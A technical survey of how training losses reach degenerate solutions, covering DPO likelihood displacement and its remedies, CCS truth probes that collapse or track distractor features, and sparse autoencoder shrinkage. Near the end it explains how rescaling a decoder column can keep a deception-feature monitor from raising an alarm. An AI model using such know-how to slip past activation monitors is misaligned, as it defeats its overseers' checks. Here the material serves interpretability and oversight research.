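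Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to its most likely output, 0.15 to the chosen answer and 0.05 to the rejected answer. A gradient step meant only to lower the rejected answer's probability also raises each other output's logit in proportion to that output's probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the chosen answer loses two-fifths of its probability.

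DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If all three outputs are single tokens with separate logits, the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly, and the same step gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. This agrees with the GPT-2 result for one-word answers. In longer answers, the two pushes follow different words and may not cancel. Squeezing and entanglement are therefore compatible explanations, and the rise of 5.85 in Pythia's most likely outputs fits the squeezing effect.

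### A penalty that covers only the answers in the data

The KL penalty should keep the policy close to the reference model, but Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss does not fully carry over this protection. They write the penalty as

Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. They then consider a weaker problem in which the sum covers only the answers that appear in the dataset, usually two per prompt. Deriving a loss from this problem gives exactly the same DPO loss, so DPO can equally be read as solving the weaker problem.

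Leaving answers out of the KL sum matters because t log t, where t is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, is negative at its minimum, t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers probability 0.4 each and a third answer 0.2, and all three have the same reward. If the policy cuts the chosen and rejected answers to 37 percent of their reference probability, they have 0.147 each and the third has 0.706. The full KL divergence is 0.60, which penalizes the change. Without the third answer's term, the sum is −0.29, so the intended penalty instead rewards moving away from the data.

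Pipano and colleagues prove that in every optimal solution of the weaker problem, each answer in the data has at most 1/e of its reference probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as every answer in it. They consider this assumption mild, since two answers are a tiny share of all possible ones. But DPO training may not reach an optimal solution. The result also guarantees only that each answer's log-probability falls by at least 1, so it cannot explain the size of the fall in Pythia.

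### When the best DPO solution lowers the best answer

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example in which it cannot. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where the three probabilities are equal.

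If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to make the first more likely than the third. This also lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best of the three. At θ = 0.1, the probabilities are 36.7, 30.1 and 33.2 percent, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the loss is already at its minimum. The best answer's probability falls only slightly, so the example shows a wrong optimum, not a full collapse. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss to make up for the policy's limits.

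### Limiting the margin

Because DPO uses the log loss, it keeps widening the margin when everyone prefers the same answer. Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the margin a target. As Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, explains, IPO uses the squared loss

(Δw − Δl − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target gap in log-probability is 5, and the loss rises on either side of it. This limits the gap, but the chosen answer's probability can still fall. The target is met if the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 2.5 and the rejected answer's falls by 2.5, but also if they fall by 10 and 15. Rho argues that using one target for every pair is too cautious for informative pairs. Its method uses a separate reward model to strengthen the training signal for close pairs and weaken it for obvious ones, but its loss also depends only on the difference between the answers.

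A hinge loss stops the updates at a set gap. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use

max(0, γ − M)

where M is the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus that of the rejected answer, and γ is between 0 and 1. Averages of −1.0 and −1.5 satisfy γ = 0.5, but so do −8.0 and −8.5. RePO therefore removes the pressure to widen the gap further without protecting the chosen answer on the way there. It still performed well. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.7 percent with RePO and 40.2 percent with DPO. Performance fell when γ was too large.

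### Adding an anchor for the chosen answer

The most direct protection is to add −λ log π(chosen) to the loss, which penalizes a low probability for the chosen answer. Several methods include this term, among them SLiC-HF, which combines it with a hinge loss. Yuan and colleagues found that the chosen answers' log-probabilities consistently rose with such methods.

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an anchor of this kind with two other terms. One penalizes very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected answer, which may contain good grammar and partly correct reasoning. For a token with probability p, this penalty is

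0.1 × [log(1 + exp(−log p − 1.25))]^2.5

The penalty is 0.04 at p = 0.29, 2.1 at p = 0.01 and 18 at p = 0.0001, so it discourages very low probabilities increasingly strongly. The other term pushes the two answers apart until their average log-probabilities differ by 1.5. SLIME therefore penalizes the collapse of either answer but does not set a strict minimum for their probabilities.

With Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.15 for DPO. Removing the anchor lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one part. Afanasyev and Iov report benchmark scores but not log-probabilities, so the results do not show whether the anchor helped by preventing displacement. DPO did better on one of the tests with Llama3.2-3B, scoring 11.1 to SLIME's 9.7.

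### Rebalancing the updates

Entanglement can also be countered by changing how strongly each update pushes the two answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the update as d_w g_w − d_l g_l. DPO gives both gradients the same weight, so d_w/d_l = 1. Let R be the length of g_l divided by the length of g_w, and let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients. When ρ is positive, a small step does not lower the chosen answer or raise the rejected one if

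ρR ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ R/ρ

In the earlier example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the ratio must be between 2 and 2.5 for the chosen answer to rise and the rejected one to fall. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both answers fall. *Reward calibration* sets the ratio to R, which is about 2.24 here. With d_l = 1, the chosen answer then rises by 0.24 and the rejected one falls by 0.53.

This guarantee covers one small step on one pair. Updates for other pairs can still lower the chosen answer's probability, and the permitted range shrinks to a point as ρ approaches 1. Chen and colleagues also estimate the gradient lengths from the output layers and smooth them over time, so the ratio they use is only approximate.

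Calibration helped most where ordinary training had failed. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44. SimPO, which applies a log loss to average log-probabilities, already scored 36.36 and gained only 0.01 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48 points.

Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies Δl by

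σ(50(s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. This gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.01 at s = 0.01. It also reduces the margin in the loss, so the upward push on the chosen answer lasts longer. The results for Pythia-410M show the difference.

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
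| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO, which adds fixed targets for the implied rewards, also kept the chosen answers' probabilities from falling. With Gate-DPO, chosen answers became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. This is good evidence that the gate works in practice, but not a guarantee. The evidence that it improves the model's answers is weaker, since the comparison of outputs used only 30 prompts.

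ACPO, the method for image descriptions, also weakens the downward push on the rejected answer, but only after the pair reaches a target margin. It keeps pushing the chosen answer up. Huang and colleagues report that this reversed the decline in the chosen answers' implied rewards.

### SquaredPO and its two conditions

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty itself. For a general f, the DPO margin becomes

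m = β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l)

where t_w and t_l are the answers' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities, and f′ is the slope of f. They propose two conditions.

- The slope f′(t) must approach −∞ as t approaches 0. The best policy then gives every answer a positive probability, which the derivation of the loss requires. This simple form of the condition applies when f is continuous, has a continuous slope for t > 0, and its slope has a limit at 0.
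- The minimum of f must lie at t = 1 or above. Otherwise the penalty on answers in the data can reward the policy for making them less likely.

| Method | f(t) | Minimum | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | 0.37 | met | not met |
| χPO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | 0.57 | met | not met |
| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | 1 | met | met |

The KL divergence fails the second condition because the slope of t log t is log t + 1, which is zero at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues show that f does not need to be convex, although earlier work also required this. The f in SquaredPO is not convex.

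They prove that the second condition is necessary to prevent displacement, under the same assumption about answers outside the data, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. In their experiments, SquaredPO still lowered the probability of chosen summaries, though by less than DPO did. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21 percent had it fall in every later pass. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the original model, as judged by GPT-4.

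| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but a win rate near 51 percent means it barely improved on the original model. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, with 7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO on MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

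### Comparing the losses in a collapsed state

We can see what each remedy protects by evaluating each loss for the two outcomes that DPO cannot distinguish. In this example, both answers have ten tokens, and every token has a log-probability of −2 under the reference model. The changes in log-probability are spread evenly over the tokens, β is 0.1, and RePO's γ is 0.5.

| Method | Loss at (+1, −1) | Loss at (−10, −12) | Limit on the margin |
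|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| IPO | 9 | 9 | fixed target |
| RePO | 0.30 | 0.30 | updates stop at γ |
| SLIME | 1.50 | 2.07 | push stops at 1.5 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| Gate-DPO | 0.61 | 1.27 | none |
| SquaredPO | 0.55 | about 0 | none |

IPO and RePO limit the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, but they still assign the same loss to any two solutions with the same margin, even if both answers are likely in one and near zero probability in the other. SLIME and Gate-DPO assign a lower loss to the solution where the chosen answer is likelier. However, Gate-DPO treats its gate as a constant during each update, so it does not strictly minimize the loss value shown. Reward calibration leaves the loss unchanged and protects the chosen answer's probability only through the direction of the updates, as a stop-gradient protects embeddings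 from collapse.

SquaredPO's loss is lower in the collapsed state, which confirms that its second condition is not sufficient. SquaredPO probably protects against collapse because its updates stop early. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 4 and the chosen answer's does not change, SquaredPO's margin is already about 22 and its update is practically zero. DPO's margin is only 0.4, and its update still has a weight of 0.40, so DPO keeps changing the model.

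### Identical answers and well-separated answers

A DPO update is zero if the chosen and rejected answers are the same text. The margin m is then zero whatever the policy does, so the weight σ(−m) stays at 0.5, but the gradients g_w and g_l are equal and cancel. This could happen in self-rewarding training, in which a model writes and judges its own answers over repeated rounds, if those answers become increasingly alike. Changing the loss would not help, because the pair contains no preference to learn, so the remedy is to collect more varied answers.

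If the answers are already well separated, the weight is close to zero, though the two gradients may still differ greatly. In RePO, the weight is exactly zero once M reaches γ. In one run, the share of pairs past that point rose from 48 percent at step 200 to 58 percent at step 400. Wu and colleagues consider this useful because training then concentrates on the harder pairs.

The margin is zero for identical answers and large for well-separated ones, but it does not show whether the chosen answer is still probable. If the chosen answer's average log-probability per token has fallen to −8.0 and the rejected answer's to −8.5, RePO with γ = 0.5 makes no further update for that pair, and the chosen answer stays improbable unless training on other pairs raises its probability. Developers therefore need to track the chosen answer's log-probability separately from the margin.

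## Probes and feature dictionaries that shrink their weights or activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training probes, has a loss term that depends only on the sum of two probabilities, much as the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. A probe whose weights are all zero minimizes this term. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, have a penalty that training can shrink toward zero without changing what the autoencoder represents. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to inspect a model's activations when its written answers may be wrong or dishonest.

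### A probe trained without labels

An ordinary probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. This doesn't help with questions that people cannot answer reliably. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

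Each question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, which gives the activations x⁺ and x⁻. The probe turns each into a probability that the text is true,

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

where θ is the list of weights, b is a single number called the bias, and σ is the same function as in DPO. One text always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is an obvious difference that has nothing to do with truth. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻.

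With p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities, the loss for one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the *confidence loss*, which is zero when at least one of them is 0. After training, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ gives the probability that the answer is "Yes".

Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

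### Consistency without confidence

If the weights and the bias are all zero, the probe outputs σ(0) = 0.5 for every text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation then add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero even though the probe carries no information. Useful probes can also reach zero consistency loss, so the degenerate probe ties with them.

The length of the weight vector controls how confident the probe's predictions are. Suppose θ · x⁺ = 1 and θ · x⁻ = −1 for some pair, with no bias. Multiplying θ by a factor k gives the following results.

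| k | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.00004 |

The answer is "Yes" in every row except the first. The consistency loss is the same throughout, so it doesn't keep the weights from shrinking.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes another route to the same collapse. A probe with weights of any length outputs 0.5 on every training example if the weights are perpendicular to all the training activations. Such weights are easy to find when examples are scarce. For instance, 600 pairs supply 1,200 activations, which span at most 1,200 dimensions. If the activation space has 4,096 dimensions, at least 2,896 independent directions are perpendicular to all of them.

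### What a constant probe pays

The confidence loss changes the comparison. A probe that outputs the same p for every text now has a loss of

(2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. A consistent probe can get as close to 0 as its weights allow.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights and bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
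| Best constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistent but hesitant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Consistent and confident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The third row shows why the confidence loss cannot work alone. A probe with zero weights and a large negative bias outputs almost 0 for every input, so it treats both a statement and its negation as false, and its confidence loss is nearly zero. The consistency loss excludes this solution, but the confidence loss is still needed to exclude a constant output of 0.5.

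The best constant is 0.4, but there is no good reason to favor it over 0.6. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, trace this bias to the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their symmetric version of the confidence loss uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good constants, each with a total loss of 0.2.

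Training is also unlikely to stall at the best constant output. Because the activations average zero, a very small weight vector hardly changes the average consistency loss. But it lowers the average of the smaller probability in each pair, as long as the two activations differ along the chosen direction. The total loss therefore falls as soon as the weights move away from zero.

### Fixing the length of the weights

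If the confidence loss served only to prevent collapse, a constraint that rules out collapsed probes should be able to replace it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this on Llama-2-7B. They fixed the length of θ at 1, which excludes zero weights, and removed every direction along which the training data has no component. The table shows average accuracy over 30 random starts.

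| Dataset | CCS | Confidence loss alone | Consistency loss alone | Consistency loss with both bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Fixing the probe's weight vector θ at unit length did not help, because θ can still point along a direction in which the activations barely vary. Suppose the activations for a pair of texts measure 0.01 and 0.02 along one direction, and 2 and −1.5 along another. The first direction gives probabilities of about 0.502 and 0.505, with a consistency loss of 0.00006. The second gives 0.88 and 0.18, with a consistency loss of 0.004. Minimizing the consistency loss alone would therefore select the first direction, even though only the second clearly separates the two texts. The confidence loss corrects this by favouring directions with large measurements,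 and Schouten and Bloem confirmed that it turns θ toward the directions of highest variance in the data.

They argue that the sum of the two measurements should be small *relative* to the measurements themselves. Along the useless direction, the sum is 0.03, which is larger than either measurement. Along the useful one, it is 0.5, a quarter of the larger measurement. One of their methods therefore minimizes the ratio

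‖(X⁺ + X⁻)θ‖² / ‖Xθ‖²

where the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the activations of the two texts in each pair, and X contains both sets. Doubling θ leaves the ratio unchanged, so shrinking the weights gains nothing. Standard linear algebra gives the solution directly, with no random start. Accuracy matched that of CCS wherever CCS was reliable. On one dataset of sentence pairs, where CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending on the random start, the ratio method scored 73 percent and a version based on differences scored 82.

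Schouten and colleagues had earlier proposed another change to the objective, which looks for a mirror plane that reflects x⁻ onto x⁺ and uses the remaining distance as the loss. If the two activations do not differ along θ, reflection cannot bring them together, and the loss stays high. They report that this variant trains more stably than CCS and otherwise performs much the same.

### Any yes-or-no feature fits

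Excluding the constant probe leaves a larger problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that CCS has a perfect solution for every yes-or-no feature of a question, whether or not the feature has anything to do with truth. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and set

p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. The probe's outputs are confident and consistent, and they vary from question to question, but the probe detects word counts.

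Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any such probe, p⁺ and p⁻ can be replaced with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions. This only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square stays the same, as does the symmetric confidence loss. Flipping the right questions therefore turns the probe into a detector of any feature without changing the loss. Flipping all of them swaps true and false, an ambiguity Burns and colleagues resolved by using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

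One of Schouten and colleagues' conditions for an ideal probe is that the measurements of x⁺ and x⁻ differ by more than some ε while θ keeps a fixed length. This minimum-gap constraint excludes the constant probe but not the word-count probe, which has as wide a gap as a truth probe.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can detect word counts only if the model's activations encode them in a suitable way. Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then trained 50 CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50 percent), and many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

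In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. An instruction-tuned model showed the effect only when the prompt repeated that opinion several times. The probes may not have tracked a belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

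In another test, the prompt described Alice, who dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts. This result is less certain, because a later replication attempt with three other models found high accuracy throughout.

### Removing the distraction

It may seem odd that "Banana" can affect CCS at all, because the word appears in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this with features that combine two others. Let the label be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let the word be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the model also represents their product, the activations contain these values:

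| Added word | Product in x⁺ | Product in x⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The feature always has opposite values on the two texts in a pair, as CCS requires, and is +1 on x⁺ exactly when the word is "Banana". Subtracting the average over all x⁺ doesn't remove the feature, because its average is already zero.

Laurito and colleagues group the pairs by the average of their two activations, then normalize each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the product is +1 in every x⁺, so subtracting the group average removes it. The grouping should not remove the truth signal, because every pair contains one true and one false text. On film reviews with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent. It also raised the accuracy of a simpler method, which uses the direction along which the pairs differ most, from 51 to 81 percent.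 A probe trained with labels reached 94 percent.

The remedy works for distractions that divide the data into groups, but Laurito and colleagues state that it does not separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist whatever the method, because a simulated person's beliefs also satisfy the rules of logic. Burns argued in 2022 that a model contains only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model trained to predict internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

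Work from 2025 uses unsupervised probes more to diagnose data and models than to detect truth. When Schouten and Bloem applied their method to a test of cause and effect, the strongest direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second-strongest predicted the correct answers with 70 percent accuracy, slightly above the 68 percent of the best CCS run. Several strong directions suggest that the pairs differ in more than truth, but finding out what each direction represents still requires labels or a close reading of examples.

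Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One of their measures compares the probe's outputs across the two statements, but a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything scores near zero on it, as some well-behaved probes do. They therefore added a contradiction index,

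p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

which is 0.5 for the constant probe and about 0.2 in their example of clear separation. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell in models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that the probes there depended on the negation and not just on an extra word.

### Sparse autoencoders and free rescaling

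CCS looks for one direction. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands or millions at once, each ideally standing for a recognizable concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies that used them on language. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain:

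f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The standard loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, is meant to keep the number of active features small.

Halving the encoder's weights and biases halves every feature activation. If the decoder's columns double in length, the reconstruction is exactly the same, but the L1 penalty is half as large. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that this can continue until the penalty is arbitrarily small. For a single feature that reconstructs the value 2, with λ = 1:

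| Feature activation | Decoder column length | Reconstruction | L1 penalty | Penalty weighted by column length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 2 |

When a sparse autoencoder's decoder weights are unconstrained, halving its activations and doubling those weights lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. The loss has no minimum, since another halving always lowers it. The features lose no information, but once the activations are small enough, an autoencoder with 1,000 active features incurs almost as small a penalty as one with ten, so little pressure toward sparsity remains.

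The usual remedy is to fix the length of every decoder column at 1, so that the activations cannot shrink without making the reconstruction worse. *Aligned Training* notes that rescaling the columns after each update needs careful coordination with the Adam optimizer. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) instead divides each column by its length within the decoder itself. *Aligned Training* avoids the constraint by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate then does not change the loss, as the last column of the table shows.

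*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the squares of the encoder's and decoder's weights. If the decoder's columns are held at unit length, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant, so only the encoder's part affects training.

Some sparse autoencoders have no decoder, so they avoid the rescaling problem, but without a reconstruction loss they could minimize the sparsity penalty by switching off every feature. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) prevents this by penalizing low variance and correlations between features, as VICReg does for embeddings.

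### The shrinkage that remains

Unit-length columns prevent unlimited shrinking, but the L1 penalty still makes activations too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single feature whose correct activation is 1. With λ = 1, the loss is

(1 − f)² + f

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs an input of 1 as f, and its loss is (1 − f)² + f, the squared error plus a penalty on the activation. The slope of this loss is −2(1 − f) + 1, which is zero at f = 1/2. The loss there is 0.75, compared with 1 for the perfect reconstruction, f = 1. Minimising the loss therefore gives half the correct value, even though the autoencoder could reproduce its input exactly.

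If the correct value is a, the same calculation gives f = a − λ/2, or zero when a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a value of 10 becomes 9.5, a value of 1 becomes 0.5, and values of 0.4 and 0.2 both become 0. The penalty therefore removes weak features but barely changes strong ones. The penalty on reward size in inverse reinforcement learning has a similar threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the single factor that would best correct the size of the reconstructions. Reconstructions from ordinary autoencoders needed enlarging, and by more as λ increased. To avoid this, they designed a *gated* autoencoder, in which one path determines whether a feature is active and another sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path. If the penalty shrinks the gate's value from 1 to 0.5, the gate stays open because its value is still positive, and the other path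 can output the full value of 1.

Gated autoencoders showed almost no shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected only its activations, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the performance gap with the gated autoencoder remained. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the ordinary autoencoder to learn worse directions, which rescaling the activations cannot fix.

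### TopK and later designs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the L1 penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their *TopK* autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the surviving values.

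One test for shrinkage keeps the set of active features fixed and adjusts their values for the best reconstruction. The values rose on average in autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty but not in TopK autoencoders. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small artificial model with known features. The adjustment raised the L1 autoencoder's activations by 22.5 percent and lowered the TopK autoencoder's by 0.05 percent.

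In a TopK autoencoder, a feature that never makes the top k receives no training signal, so it may stay at zero permanently. Training causes this collapse even though using the feature would lower the loss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died this way without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7 percent in an autoencoder with 16 million features by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and training dead features to predict the remaining error.

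A dictionary can avoid shrinkage and still learn the wrong features. Bal compared both designs on the artificial model, counting a true feature as recovered if some decoder column pointed in nearly the same or opposite direction.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
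| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK did better when both designs used about four features. But the TopK autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest true features, so a low error is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

Even a recovered feature can have zero activation whenever the true feature is present. Bal found this in 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. This happened partly because the artificial model stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. A single decoder column matches both, but ReLU lets it activate for only one of them. On the same test, one of seven matched concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 failed in this way.

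TopK uses a fixed number of features for every input, while later designs let complex inputs use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU does this by learning a threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK by fixing the total for a batch instead of the number for each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that reconstruction alone is not enough to rank these designs. In one artificial test they cite, TopK's recovery of true features fell from 98.4 percent at k = 20 to 23.4 percent at k = 50.

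Evidence that the features are useful is also mixed. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers steered a model to answer in a chosen language. Editing the activations directly scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for editing them through a sparse autoencoder. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. Some interpretability scores were similar for autoencoders trained on ordinary models and on models with random weights, so a high score does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned.

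### Lost scale and lost information

As with the two-feature scorer, scaling up the weights restores a probe whose weights are very small, but not one whose weights are exactly zero. Rescaling an autoencoder loses nothing at any scale, because the decoder weights grow as the activations shrink, and the two changes cancel. Ordinary shrinkage is only partly reversible. If it reduces activations of 10 and 1 to 9.5 and 0.5, adding 0.5 restores them, but if it reduces 0.4 and 0.2 to 0, no correction can tell them apart.

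Fixing the length of the weights prevents degenerate solutions in a feature dictionary's decoder but not in a CCS probe. Rescaling changes only the lengths of the decoder's columns, so holding those lengths constant prevents it. A CCS probe of fixed length can still end up with a useless direction, just as labels that a model picks to agree with each other can still be wrong.

Scale still matters to anyone who uses the activations. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a feature for deception exceeds 0.5. If the feature's decoder column has length 1, an activation of 2 triggers the alarm. Rescaling the column to length 1,000 shrinks that activation to 0.002, which is too small to trigger it. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise researchers who compare autoencoders to record how each one normalizes its decoder.

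## Critics and verifiers whose output barely varies

A critic can predict nearly the same reward at every point in a response while the real chance of success rises and falls, just as a CCS probe can output 0.5 for every statement. Its predictions may still differ between responses, but they don't show which steps helped or hurt. Verifiers, models that judge another model's arguments, can also end up giving the same output every time. The cause is often the other model, whose arguments may contain nothing worth checking.

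### One target for every token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a reinforcement learning method that trains a critic alongside the policy. On a math problem, the reward R usually arrives only at the end, as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before each token, the critic predicts R from the state, which is the prompt and the response so far. The best prediction is the *value* of the state, the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there.

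Let vₜ be the critic's prediction just before token t. In the simplest version of PPO, the advantage of that token is

Aₜ = R − vₜ

so neighbouring advantages differ by Aₜ − Aₜ₊₁ = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. If a token raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, its advantage is 0.4 higher than that of the next token. If the predictions are flat, every token has the same advantage, as in GRPO. Training then pushes down a correct opening step in a failed proof as hard as the mistake that ruined it.

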